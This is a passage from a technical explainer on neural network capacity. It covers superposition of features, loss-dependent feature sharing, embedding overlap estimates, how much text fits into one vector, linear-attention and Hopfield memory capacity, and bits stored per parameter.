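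When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage over the obvious solution disappeared for sparse inputs. A network trained with mixing also lost its advantage as soon as they trained it further without mixing, so mixing did more than aid training. Replacing M with random numbers preserved the advantage, which grew as the size of those numbers increased to about 0.03. Shi and colleagues caution that these curves come from single runs without error bars. Weights built by hand from M also beat the obvious solution but did not match the trained network, so the full mechanism remains unexplained.

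A limit from the last section accounts for much of this. The network's outputs are linear readouts of 50 numbers, which can explain at most half the variance of 100 uncorrelated targets with equal variance. The obvious solution already explains half, so with sparse inputs and no mixing, sharing neurons cannot noticeably reduce the squared error. Mixing makes the targets correlated, so 50 numbers can explain more than half their variance. Consistent with this, Bhagat and colleagues also found that the trained weights lay mostly in the 50 directions with the largest eigenvalues of M.

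Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) therefore changed the measure of error in the next experiment, reported in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the bypass, which left ReLU(x) as the only target. On average, two of the 100 inputs were nonzero at a time. When they trained the network on squared error, it again learned half of the functions and ignored the rest. They then trained it on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily. Under squared error, one error of 1 adds as much to the total as 100 errors of 0.1, but under the fourth power it adds as much as 10,000 of them.

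The new network learned all 100 functions about equally well. The standard deviation of the error across functions was about 3% of the mean, compared with 99.9% under squared error. The obvious solution's fourth-power loss was 28 times the new network's. Loss exponents from 2.5 to 8 all gave similarly even errors.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out how the network does this. Each input has large positive weights, around 0.34, to between five and seven neurons and slightly negative weights to the rest. Between 10 and 12 inputs share each neuron. The output weights nearly match a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the standard least-squares way to undo them. To test this account, they moved the neuron outputs produced by one input to the neurons of another. In every pair they tested, the network's largest output was then the one for the second input.

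A simplified network with three adjustable numbers, given the list of which neurons serve which inputs, had a loss only 13% higher. A designed list worked as well as the trained one if any two inputs shared few neurons. This arrangement closely resembles the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues, although their construction computes ANDs of yes-or-no features.

This is good evidence that a trained network can share neurons to compute more functions than it has neurons, at least at a ratio of two to one. It computes them only approximately, because the outputs rise with a slope of about 0.81 instead of 1. Shrinking the outputs reduces leakage into the outputs of absent inputs. The limit on squared error still applies, so the network's total squared error is not meaningfully lower than that of the obvious solution. The network gains by spreading its error evenly. The three papers also come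 from overlapping teams, and Heimersheim is an author of all of them.

A separate group, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), has since found the same effect of the loss in larger networks. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, they trained networks with 50 to 400 neurons on both losses and calculated how many features can be present at once before at least one feature has no linear readout with a cut-off that works for every combination. With squared error, the limit was about one feature at every width. With the fourth power and twice as many features as neurons, it rose from 4.5 at 50 neurons to 10.5 at 400. Doubling the number of features at 200 neurons lowered the limit from 8.0 to 5.6. The advantage over untrained random directions narrowed from 42% at 50 neurons to 18% at 400.

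## How close do trained networks come to the limits?

Comparing a trained network with these limits requires a list of its features. For networks trained on artificial data, researchers have that list because they generated the data. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so researchers use stand-ins, such as the vectors for single words.

### Which features get a dimension

Elhage and colleagues built the best-known artificial case in 2022. Each of m features is 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network stores feature i along a direction aᵢ in d dimensions, adds the stored features together to form the activation vector h, and reads feature i back as ReLU(aᵢ·h + bᵢ), where bᵢ is an adjustable constant. Training minimises the squared errors, each weighted by an importance that the researchers set for that feature.

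In the first experiment, the network had two dimensions in which to store five features of unequal importance. When all five were always present, it stored the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored the four most important in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

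This pattern arises because representing another feature removes the error of ignoring it but adds interference with the features already there. In a network without the ReLU, this interference always adds at least as much error as representing the feature removes, so the network never stores more than d features. The ReLU removes negative interference when only one feature is present, and a slightly negative bᵢ also removes small positive interference. The remaining error comes mainly from inputs with several features present, which become rare faster than the features themselves do.

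The smallest case, two features in one dimension, can be worked out by hand. Let p be the probability that a feature is present, and let the second feature be r times as important as the first, with r at most 1. Dropping the second feature and always guessing its average costs r(p/3 − p²/4). Storing the two along +1 and −1 causes an error only when both are present, and the error then equals the smaller of the two values, which costs (1 + r)p²/6. Sharing is therefore cheaper when

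p < 4r/(2 + 5r)

For equally important features, the threshold is 0.57. This is higher than the one third for yes-or-no features because two different values only partly cancel. If the second feature is a tenth as important, the threshold falls to 0.16.

Elhage and colleagues mapped this case by training ten networks at each combination of sparsity and relative importance. The networks dropped the extra feature, let it share the dimension or gave it the whole dimension, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. They call this a phase change because the best layout switches abruptly where the loss curves of two layouts cross. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) makes all features equally important and distinguishes full representation from partial representation, in which directions already overlap but the network still drops some features.

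### Fractions of a dimension

To measure how much room a feature gets, Elhage and colleagues defined its dimensionality as

Dᵢ = ‖aᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(âᵢ·aⱼ)²

where âᵢ is aᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. If all directions are unit vectors, Dᵢ is 1 divided by 1 plus the squared overlaps with the other features.

| Arrangement | Features and dimensions | Sum of squared overlaps with the others | Dᵢ |
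|---|---|---|---|
| Own dimension | 1 in 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 in 3 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 in 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 in 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 in 2 | 3/2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 in 3 | 5/3 | 3/8 |

In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the measured values clustered at these fractions. Opposite pairs were the most common arrangement over a wide range of sparsity. Larger arrangements tended to split into small groups in perpendicular subspaces, so features in different groups did not interfere. Elhage and colleagues suspected that these neat shapes were partly specific to their toy model.

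In every row of the table, the number of features times the fraction equals the number of dimensions, d. The fractions Dᵢ can never add up to more than d, and a result from Borobia and colleagues gives a short proof. Suppose feature i is read along its own direction, scaled so that the feature at value 1 gives a reading of 1. The squared readings caused by the other features, each at value 1, then add up to 1/Dᵢ − 1. The smallest total that any linear readout can achieve is 1/hᵢ − 1, where hᵢ is the feature's leverage. The best readout does at least as well as the feature's own direction, so Dᵢ is at most hᵢ. The leverages are the diagonal entries of a projection matrix, so they add up to its rank, which is at most d.

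This limits how much room features get, but not how many there are. A million features in 4,096 dimensions get 0.004 of a dimension each on average, which can still be enough if only a few are present at once.

### Does overlap explain why wider models do better?

Larger language models predict text better, and their loss, the measure of error that training minimises, falls roughly as a power of their size. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, propose that overlapping features cause much of this fall. They trained toy networks on 10,240 features of unequal frequency, at widths from 8 to 1,024. To control how much the features overlapped, they varied weight decay, which normally shrinks the weights during training. Shrinking the weights made the networks drop rare features, while reversing the decay, so that training pushed every feature's direction towards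 length 1, made them keep all the features.

In the networks that dropped features, the loss came from the missing features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, and a network of width d keeps the d most common features, the loss falls roughly as 1/d^(α−1). With α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%.

In the networks that represented every feature, the loss came from interference between features. Squared error grows with the squared overlap between their directions, which averages about 1/d in a network of width d, so doubling the width should halve the loss, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. The fitted exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different frequency distributions. The pattern changed only when frequencies were very uneven, with α above 1.5. A network can fit about d²/2 features with overlaps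 near 1/√d, and any rarer features beyond that number have larger overlaps.

Liu and colleagues then studied four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature, with its direction given by the vector the model uses to score that token as the next one. The average squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the model's width. They fitted the loss as C/d^a plus a constant for each model family and set of texts, and found a = 0.91 ± 0.04. At that exponent, doubling the width removes 47% of the part of the loss that depends on width. Published results for the Chinchilla models convert to an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

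The fit is suggestive but does not show that interference causes the loss. Wider models in these families are also deeper, and Liu and colleagues do not know how the loss depends on depth. They expect the parts of the loss that depend on width and depth to fall at similar rates if designers balance the two, but then the exponent does not isolate the effect of width. An earlier theory also predicts a loss proportional to 1/width, from averaging over many noisy parts that do the same job, although Liu and colleagues argue that it applies mainly to models that are large relative to their task. They varied the amount of sharing only in the toy networks, whose equations they did not solve. The strongest test would be to vary the amount of sharing in a language model of fixed size and see whether the loss changes too.

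### Estimating the tolerated overlap from word vectors

*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) estimates ε, the overlap a model tolerates between directions, and from it the number of directions the model has room for. The estimate uses the embedding matrix, where a language model looks up a vector for each token it receives. Guha computed the overlap of every pair of these vectors in 45 open models. Unrelated tokens mostly have overlaps near zero, while pairs such as "cat" and "cats" form a tail of higher values. Guha set ε to the mean overlap plus two standard deviations, as a rough boundary between the two groups.

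The models fell into two classes, 31 with ε below 0.1 and 14 with ε above 0.2. The second class consists mostly of smaller models that use one matrix both to look up tokens and to score the next token, but it also includes OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B. Guha does not estimate capacity for this class because the formula gives meaninglessly large numbers.

To turn ε into a count, Guha had a program push up to 32,000 vectors apart in up to 4,096 dimensions and fitted a curve to the results:

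m = d·exp(dε²/C), with C ≈ 1.29

At ε = 0, the random formula gives only one direction, although d perpendicular directions are possible. Including the factor d corrected this and reduced the average error of the fit from 975% to 8%.

A better arrangement can exceed the resulting number, which Guha calls an upper bound, because the formula was fitted only to arrangements found by searches. The Reed–Solomon construction fits 13.8 million directions into 3,721 dimensions with overlaps of at most 3/61, while the formula gives 3.9 million for the same dimensions and overlap. Extrapolating from the searches is also risky. For Llama 2 7B, the formula gives 2.2 billion directions, but a version with four fitted constants, which matches the searches slightly better, gives 40 million.

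The next table uses the version with four constants. Its fourth column shows 2/√d, the ε that the same method would give for random embeddings.

| Model | Width d | Measured ε | ε for random embeddings | Estimated capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 2 | 2,560 | 0.055 | 0.040 | 460,000 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 0.031 | 4.0 × 10⁷ |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7,168 | 0.059 | 0.024 | 1.2 × 10⁹ |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 4.4 × 10⁷ |
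| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 0.100 | 0.022 | 8.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 1.2 × 10¹¹ |

The two 70B models have the same width, but their estimates differ by a factor of nearly 200 million. The difference comes entirely from ε, which is squared in the exponent. Guha accepts that the absolute numbers are unreliable and recommends using them only to compare models. But even comparisons are hard to interpret, because more overlap between a model's embeddings raises its estimated capacity, whether or not the model can tolerate that overlap.

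Guha also finds that wider models in the first class have a smaller ε, and suggests that they may use the extra width to make readout more reliable rather than to fit more features. A simpler explanation is that random vectors also overlap less in wider spaces, as the fourth column shows.

The comparison with random vectors also undermines the claim that training packs embeddings more tightly than chance. Guha argues that at the ε of Llama 2 7B, the formula for random vectors allows fewer than 300 directions, while the model has 32,000 tokens. But the formula requires the overlap of every pair to stay below ε, and the model's embeddings do not meet that requirement. If their overlaps are roughly normally distributed, about ten million of the 512 million pairs exceed ε. Among 32,000 random vectors of the same width, only about 19,000 pairs would.

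### Can token vectors stand in for features?

Both studies treat token vectors as a guide to the features inside a model. Guha does this because embeddings and later activation vectors occupy the same d-dimensional space, and every layer reads this space through inner products. The same geometry therefore limits both, though training could still arrange the two very differently.

Results for token embeddings may not apply to a model's other features. In models with separate input and output matrices, Guha found that the two vectors for the same token are nearly perpendicular, and that the overlaps in the two matrices have different distributions. Liu and colleagues measured the output matrix and Guha the input matrix, so even for tokens the answer depends on which matrix one measures. Each token also has the same embedding in every context, whereas features such as "this text is sarcastic"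 depend on many tokens and appear only in later layers.

In Gemma 7B, one of the 14 models with high overlap, ε is 0.999, so many of its token vectors point in almost the same direction. The model can still tell its tokens apart. A readout can ignore a large component that all the vectors share, as in the construction of Garg and colleagues with overlaps of about 0.9. Guha leaves open whether the 14 models store their internal features in near-orthogonal directions. The direct test, which Guha proposes for future work, is to measure overlaps in the activation vectors of the middle layers.

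### Is being close to the minimum a sign of learning?

Borobia and colleagues show that a network has not necessarily found an efficient arrangement when its directions have nearly the lowest possible average overlap. They divided the average squared interference under the best linear readout by the smallest average that the argument behind the Welch bound allows, so a score of 1 is the best possible. Seven sets of random directions scored between 1.0000 and 1.0005.

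All 40 matrices scored from trained systems did worse than matrices of random directions with the same shape, with scores from 1.0055 to 1.2018. Of these, 24 came from sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned list. The other 16 were weight matrices from a language model.

The score depends only on how evenly the features share the available leverage, and it equals 1 exactly when all shares are the same. Random directions get nearly equal shares, so they score close to 1 without representing anything. Unequal shares also raise the score only slightly. With ten times as many features as dimensions, the score rises only to 1.046 when half of the features get 20% more than the average share and the other half get 20% less.

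Training a sparse autoencoder could itself make the shares uneven, so Borobia and colleagues repeated the procedure on a copy of the language model with random weights. In all ten layers they compared, the score fell back to between 1.0038 and 1.0065. The excess in the trained model's dictionaries therefore comes mostly from what the model learned.

Closeness to the minimum is therefore not evidence of learning, and the same caution applies to the overlaps of about 1/d that Liu and colleagues measured in language models. The departure from the minimum is more informative. It makes the worst case worse, since a linear readout with a cut-off is certain to fail for some feature with 4 to 40 fewer features present than in random directions of the same shape. But it need not be a defect, because a network that gives frequent or important features more room will have uneven shares and may make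 fewer errors on typical inputs. The lists from sparse autoencoders are also only estimates of a model's features, so their scores could differ from those of the real features.

### What changes the amount of sharing

Features that occur together interfere more often than features that don't, and this affects how trained networks arrange them. When Elhage and colleagues made certain features always appear together, their toy networks stored them in perpendicular directions if there was room. If there wasn't, the networks stored them side by side, so that the interference at least had the right sign. With still less room, two such features merged into one direction that recorded only their sum. Features that never appeared together ended up in opposite directions.

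In a network with ten dimensions and two groups of ten features, the directions within each group were nearly perpendicular, and the overlaps were between the groups. If language models arrange features the same way, the features present in any one text could interfere much less than we would expect from the average overlap.

Adversarial training can also reduce superposition, the sharing of dimensions among features. It adds adversarial examples to the training data, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), by Gorton and Lewis, found this reduction in toy networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Changing the amount of superposition also changed how easily the networks could be fooled.

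*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) attributes the reduction to dropped features. Elimadi made 30 of the 100 features strong and the other 70 weak, with values a thirtieth as large. The network dropped exactly the 70 weak features after adversarial training at all four levels of sparsity tested, but dropped none after ordinary training at the two highest levels.

The experiment's design makes this result nearly inevitable. At the highest sparsity tested, the attack could shift an input by about five times the value of a weak feature, so storing weak features would have helped a network under attack very little. The experiment shows that adversarial training can reduce sharing by discarding features. How much this happens in real networks, where features vary continuously in strength, remains untested.

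A network that learns one task after another has to fit new features alongside the old ones. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) trained a network on a series of artificial tasks, each with its own features, and kept some old examples in the training data. Overlap between features dipped at the start of each new task, then grew beyond its earlier level, and it was higher for rarer features. The network mainly forgot features that had both short vectors and high overlap, while features with long vectors survived similar overlap. Wasilewski and colleagues inferred this pattern of forgetting from a flexible curve fitted to small simulations, so it remains a hypothesis for larger networks.

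### The missing numbers

Nobody can say what share of its capacity a language model uses, because m and k are both unknown for real models. Guha's formula estimates how many directions could fit, but even an exact figure would not show how many features a model has learned. The vocabulary size is known, but counting tokens leaves out every feature that spans several of them. Sparse autoencoders have produced lists of millions of features, but the people who train them choose how long the list is.

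Researchers usually estimate k as the average number of listed directions that the same autoencoders use for one activation vector. That number depends on how strongly the training penalises or limits the use of many directions, so it is also partly the researchers' choice. In toy models, researchers set k directly. Liu and colleagues used an average of one feature per input in most of their experiments and found that the loss grew roughly in proportion to this average.

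It is more important to estimate k accurately than m, because the width needed in the typical case is proportional to k but grows only with the logarithm of m. A threefold error in k can change whether a model appears to be well within the limit or well past it.

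## How much can a network keep in its working memory and its weights?

The widths in the earlier sections come from interference between overlapping directions. A more basic limit is that a memory cannot hold more messages than it has distinguishable states, whatever its layout or readout. This limit does not depend on features or directions, so it also applies to the text a language model is reading and the facts in its weights.

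### Counting distinguishable vectors

Suppose each of the d entries of a vector lies between −R and R, and a readout can distinguish two values only if they differ by at least r. Each entry then has at most 1 + 2R/r distinguishable values, so the whole vector carries at most

d·log₂(1 + 2R/r) bits

With R = 1 and r = 0.01, an entry has 201 distinguishable values, or 7.65 bits, and 4,096 entries carry about 31,000 bits. Shi and colleagues use this bound to explain why width limits the amount of information only once the precision or the noise is fixed. If r can be as small as we like, one entry can hold a whole library, with the text written as digits after the decimal point. An error of 0.005 would destroy everything after the first two digits. For normally distributed noise, Shannon's formula gives a similar limit of ½·log₂(1 + s) bits per entry, where s is the variance of the signal divided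 by that of the noise. At s = 100, this is 3.3 bits.

The counting bound is far looser than the limits for linear readouts. Specifying one of the 4 × 10¹⁰¹ sets of twenty items out of a million takes 338 bits, which fit into 22 numbers of 16 bits each. The random codes in the third section used 2,950 dimensions for the same task. With the extra dimensions, a single inner product is enough to check any item, even when the vector is slightly noisy.

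### Pressing a text into one vector

A language model normally receives one vector per token. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested how much text one vector can hold. They placed a vector in front of a text and adjusted it over up to 5,000 steps so that the model, with its weights unchanged, would predict the text token by token. They counted a length as successful if the model predicted at least 99% of the tokens correctly when given the correct preceding ones.

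Llama 3.1 8B reproduced up to 1,568 tokens from a single vector, both for published books and for fan fiction too recent to be in its training data. For random words, it reached 792. A model can predict part of any ordinary text without the vector, so the number of tokens overstates what the vector contributes. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also measured information gain, the number of bits the vector saves when the model encodes the text.

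| Model | Entries in the vector | Longest book passage, in tokens | Longest random text, in tokens | Information gain for books, in bits | Bits per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 80 | 65 | 396 | 0.52 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 139 | 793 | 0.39 |
| Mamba 1.4B | 2,048 | 512 | 288 | 1,600 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 1.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 1.19 |

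Each entry has 16 bits, so even the best model used only about 7% of the counting bound. The vector also takes up more disk space than the plain text. A comparison in bits is more informative than one in tokens, because a token of ordinary text takes far fewer bits to specify than an arbitrary one. For each Llama model, the information gain was also similar for books, fan fiction and random words, while the number of tokens varied widely. The shortfall looks smaller in tokens, since the 65,536 bits of the largest vector could specify 3,862 arbitrary tokens from Llama's vocabulary and the vector added 1,094 correct tokens for books, 28% as many.

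Part of the shortfall comes from the model that reads the vector. Pythia 1.4B and Llama 3.2 1B have vectors of the same width, but their information gains differ by a factor of 2.7. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) removed all but the first few layers of several models and briefly retrained what was left. Llama 3.1 8B could recover 97 tokens from a vector with one layer, 400 with four, and 1,438 with all 32. Another part comes from duplication. Kuratov and colleagues found that different starting points led to very different vectors for the same text, which leaves fewer vectors for other texts.

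Meeting the 99% criterion also did not ensure that a model could reproduce the text on its own. When Llama 3.1 8B had to continue from its own output instead of the correct text, its accuracy on 1,568 tokens fell from 99.96% to about 40% on average. The few errors it made with the correct text were mostly in the first two tokens, and an early error led to more when it continued from its own output. Tarasov and colleagues avoided this by lengthening the text one token at a time and requiring perfect reconstruction at every step, which gave the average of 1,438 tokens for the full model. Restricting the search to 256 adjustable dimensions raised the average to 1,697, so the lower figure partly reflects the search method and is not a hard limit.

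A vector that lets a model reproduce a text perfectly may still be useless for anything else. Tarasov and colleagues placed such vectors before multiple-choice questions whose text the model could also read in full. On one common-sense completion test, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 62% to 41%. When they blocked the vector's influence on the first several layers, accuracy recovered, but the model could no longer reproduce the text. The experiments show that a vector can hold over a thousand tokens, but not that a model can reason with a text stored this way.

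### A working memory of fixed size

In normal use, a language model has to remember a text while reading it, without thousands of adjustment steps. For each token, an attention layer computes key, value and query vectors. The key serves as an address, the value is the content stored there, and the query is used to retrieve the values whose keys match it.

Linear attention stores all the pairs in one table of numbers, the state. It adds the outer product of each new key and value, which is the table of all products of an entry of the key and an entry of the value. To read, the layer multiplies the state by a query q, which returns each stored value multiplied by q's inner product with its key:

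reading = (q·k₁)v₁ + (q·k₂)v₂ + … + (q·kₙ)vₙ

*Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) notes that this is a form of binding by outer products, which Paul Smolensky described in 1990. Mamba and other state-space models also carry a fixed-size state from token to token and use similar updates.

If the keys are perpendicular unit vectors, a query equal to one of them returns its value exactly. This works for at most as many pairs as a key has entries. For example, if keys have two entries and values are single numbers, storing 5 under (1, 0) and 2 under (0, 1) gives the state (5, 2), and both values can be read exactly. Storing 10 under a third key, (0.6, 0.8), adds (6, 8) to the state. The state is then (11, 10), and the query (1, 0) returns 11 instead of 5.

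Plain addition also cannot replace a value, as *KDA+* (2026) points out. Storing 5 and later 7 under the same key makes the reading 12. The delta rule solves this by first reading what the state already returns for the new key, then adding only the difference:

new state = old state + β × (outer product of k and the error), where error = v − current reading for k

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error to correct. With β = 1 and a key of length 1, storing 7 after 5 under the same key makes that key return exactly 7. In the example with three keys, the state (5, 2) returns 4.6 for the third key. The error is 5.4, so the update adds 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) and the state becomes (8.24, 6.32). The third key now returns exactly 10. The key (1, 0) returns 8.24, which is wrong but closer to 5 than the 11 it would return if the update had added the full 10 × (0.6, 0.8). No state could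 return all three values, because any state that returns 5 and 2 for the first two keys must return 4.6 for the third.

*Gated Slot Attention-2* (2026) describes the update as one step of gradient descent on the squared error of the reading. *Depth Memory* (2026) traces this update to the Widrow–Hoff rule of 1960, and the plain sum of outer products to Teuvo Kohonen's associative memory of 1972. Many current designs also have a forget gate, which shrinks the old state before each update, as in the fading memory of the third section.

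### How many pairs a state can hold

A noisy reading is good enough if the value comes from a known list and the model only has to pick the best match. Suppose the keys and values are random codes of length 1, and let S be the number of entries in the state, that is, the entries of a key times the entries of a value. Every other stored pair changes the score of a listed value by the overlap of the two keys times the overlap of the two values, which has variance 1/S. The estimate for bound pairs from the third section, where this variance was 1/d, therefore applies with S in place of d. If the list has V values, errors become common when the number of stored pairs reaches about

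S/(4·ln V)

The number of key-value pairs a layer can keep distinct depends on the total size of its state, so the layer can identify values correctly even when it holds more pairs than a key has dimensions.

Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) measured this capacity in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* by training small models to recall random pairs. With 4,096 possible values, the models retrieved about S/32 pairs, compared with S/33 from the formula. With a vocabulary four times larger, they retrieved about S/36, compared with S/39. The agreement is closer than one would expect from such a rough estimate, since trained models choose their own keys and values. With S fixed, neither changing the number of parameters from 0.27 to 4.4 million nor most ways of dividing the state into smaller tables had much effect. As in the formula, accuracy declined smoothly as the number of pairs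 increased.

Retrieving S/32 values of 12 bits each amounts to 0.375 bits per entry of the state, close to the 0.4 to 0.5 bits per dimension that Frady and colleagues found for sums of random codes. *Triadic Linear Attention* argues that forget gates and the delta rule manage the state better but don't change its size, so increasing capacity requires a larger state.

### Keeping every key

Ordinary attention, also called softmax attention, stores each key-value pair separately in a list that grows with the text. For each query q, it gives key kᵢ a weight proportional to exp(β·q·kᵢ), with the weights adding up to 1, and returns the weighted average of the values. A larger β puts more of the weight on the best match. The table shows what the three methods return in the three-key example, using β = 20 for ordinary attention.

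| Query | Correct value | Plain addition | Delta rule | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 5 | 11 | 8.24 | 5.00 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 10 | 6.32 | 2.14 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 10 | 14.6 | 10 | 9.85 |

The same contrast exists between two generations of Hopfield networks. John Hopfield's 1982 network has N neurons, each +1 or −1, and stores patterns of N signs as a sum of outer products of each pattern with itself. Given a damaged pattern, it updates its neurons repeatedly until they settle. When the network is in one of P stored random patterns, each neuron receives a signal of size 1 toward its correct sign, plus interference with variance P/N. At P = 0.14N, the interference is typically 0.37 in size and reverses about 0.4% of the neurons, but these errors feed into the next update. Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated in 1985 that the network settles close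 to the stored pattern if it holds fewer than about 0.14 patterns per neuron, and that recall collapses above this level. Linear attention degrades gradually because its readings do not feed back into the same memory.

Modern Hopfield networks compare the current state with each stored pattern and apply a steep function, such as an exponential, to the result. Their capacity grows exponentially with the number of neurons, N. Ramsauer and colleagues showed in *Hopfield Networks Is All You Need* (2020) that one update of such a network has the same formula as ordinary attention.

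A short calculation shows where the exponential comes from. If the keys are coin-flip codes with d entries and the query equals one of them, then m other keys together receive, on average, at most m·exp(β²/(2d) − β) times the weight of the matching key. With d = 128 and β = 30, a million other keys receive about three millionths of its weight. If β can grow in proportion to d, the number of keys can grow exponentially with d while the combined weight of the others stays small.

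This capacity is consistent with the counting bound, because the memory grows with every stored pair. A layer of width 1,024 keeps 2,048 numbers per token, or about 34 million for a text of 16,000 tokens. In the models that Lindqvist and Orvieto trained, a linear attention layer has a state of about 130,000 numbers, however long the text is. Hybrid models use ordinary attention in some layers and a state of fixed size in the others. Their memory grows more slowly with the text, and the ordinary attention layers still keep every key.

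### Recall and copying in trained models

Early comparisons clearly favoured ordinary attention. Arora and colleagues introduced the random-pair test in *Zoology* (2023) and found that models with less compute-intensive replacements for attention were worse at recalling earlier input. Their later work on the Based model linked recall to the size of the state, and *Repeat After Me* (2024), by Jelassi and colleagues, did the same for copying. By the counting bound, a state of b bits can reproduce every possible string of L tokens only if L·log₂ V is at most b, where V is the vocabulary size.

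The newer experiments suggest that this storage limit is not what holds back current models. A state of 130,000 16-bit numbers has enough bits for about 140,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single layers with a state of this size specifically for recall, and the best one copied 3,743 of 4,096 random tokens correctly. In the random-pair test, which had 4,096 pairs in a text of 16,000 tokens, a layer with the delta rule retrieved 3,442 pairs and one with plain addition retrieved 3,018. Designs with a separate forget gate for each part of the key did much worse at copying. Kimi Delta Attention, one of these designs, copied only 1,988 tokens correctly because many of its gates never learned to stay open and kept erasing the state.

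Full language models with the same state size recalled far less after ordinary training. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained models of about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens of web text, then gave them a passage followed by a copy of it. The table shows how often the models predicted the next token of the copy correctly, given the correct preceding tokens.

| Length of passage and training | DeltaNet (delta rule) | Ordinary attention |
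|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens, language training only | 56% | 95.4% |
| 4,096 tokens, language training only | about 50% | 33% |
| 4,096 tokens, after extra training on copying | 99.8% | 100% |

DeltaNet scored about 50% even without seeing the passage, so at 4,096 tokens the passage hardly helped it. Ordinary attention also failed at that length, but because the passage and its copy together were longer than any text in its training, and its way of encoding positions did not work at the greater length. After the training on copying, ordinary attention again fell to 3% at 8,192 tokens, while DeltaNet declined gradually to 62% at 16,384.

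The extra training shows that a fixed state can hold thousands of tokens, but it also lowered DeltaNet's accuracy on text without an earlier copy from 49% to 22%. Lindqvist and Orvieto suspect that models don't learn recall well because ordinary text seldom requires it. Only 1.7% of the tokens in their sample completed a rare word pair that had already occurred in the same text. On these tokens, the four fixed-state designs had a clearly higher loss than ordinary attention, but on all other tokens they were about equal. The gap was largest when a rare word returned after at least 512 tokens and followed the same word as before. In those cases, the fixed-state designs gave the correct word roughly half the probability that ordinary attention did.

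To test this explanation, the researchers repeated some sentences within the training texts and gave more weight to tokens that were easier to predict from a long context. They made these changes only in the last fifth of training and kept the architecture the same. This closed the gap with normally trained ordinary attention on distant word pairs, but made general text prediction slightly worse. The same training changes also help ordinary attention, so the result does not show that the two designs are equally good at recall. All of these models are also small by current standards.

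### Facts stored in weights

A weight matrix can store facts in the same way as the state of linear attention, with a key for each subject and a value for each answer, but training sets the weights once and the model then uses them for every text. By the estimate above, a plain sum of outer products in a matrix with S weights holds about S/(4·ln V) facts, each with one of V possible answers. Each answer carries log₂ V bits, so the matrix stores about 0.36 bits per weight for any V. Nichani, Lee and Bietti proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) that the number of facts such memories can store grows in proportion to the number of parameters, apart from logarithmic factors. Their result covers single matrices and small networks with a hidden layer.

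Weights trained on all the facts together can hold more than a plain sum can. According to classical results from the 1960s to the 1980s, a single-layer network can store up to 2 bits per parameter. Researchers have to measure the figure for whole language models.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and a model could lower its loss only by memorising. They measured memorisation as the number of bits saved, over all sequences, by encoding them with the trained model's probabilities. As the data set grew, this total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 complete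 sequences.

Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier estimated about 2 bits per parameter, according to both Morris and colleagues and *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024). Allen-Zhu and Li used invented biographies and counted the information in facts that the model could reproduce, such as a person's place of birth. The two figures measure different things. A model that learns biographies also has to learn how sentences express the facts and how to retrieve a fact from the person's name, and Allen-Zhu and Li's count excludes the capacity used for this. Morris and colleagues counted every improvement in the probabilities, including those too small to produce a correct answer. If a model raises a token's probability from 1/2,048 to 1/4, encoding the token takes 2 bits instead of 11. This adds 9 bits to the total even if the model gives another token a higher probability.

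Results from other set-ups vary just as much. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, small networks learned a random table that assigned a number to each pair of numbers, and stored 2.9 bits per parameter. When the researchers trained only the embeddings and left the other weights random, the networks stored 0.4 bits per trained parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the approach of Morris and colleagues to random labels in another family of networks and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. All of these figures show how much the networks stored after training, so none is an upper limit on what the weights could hold.

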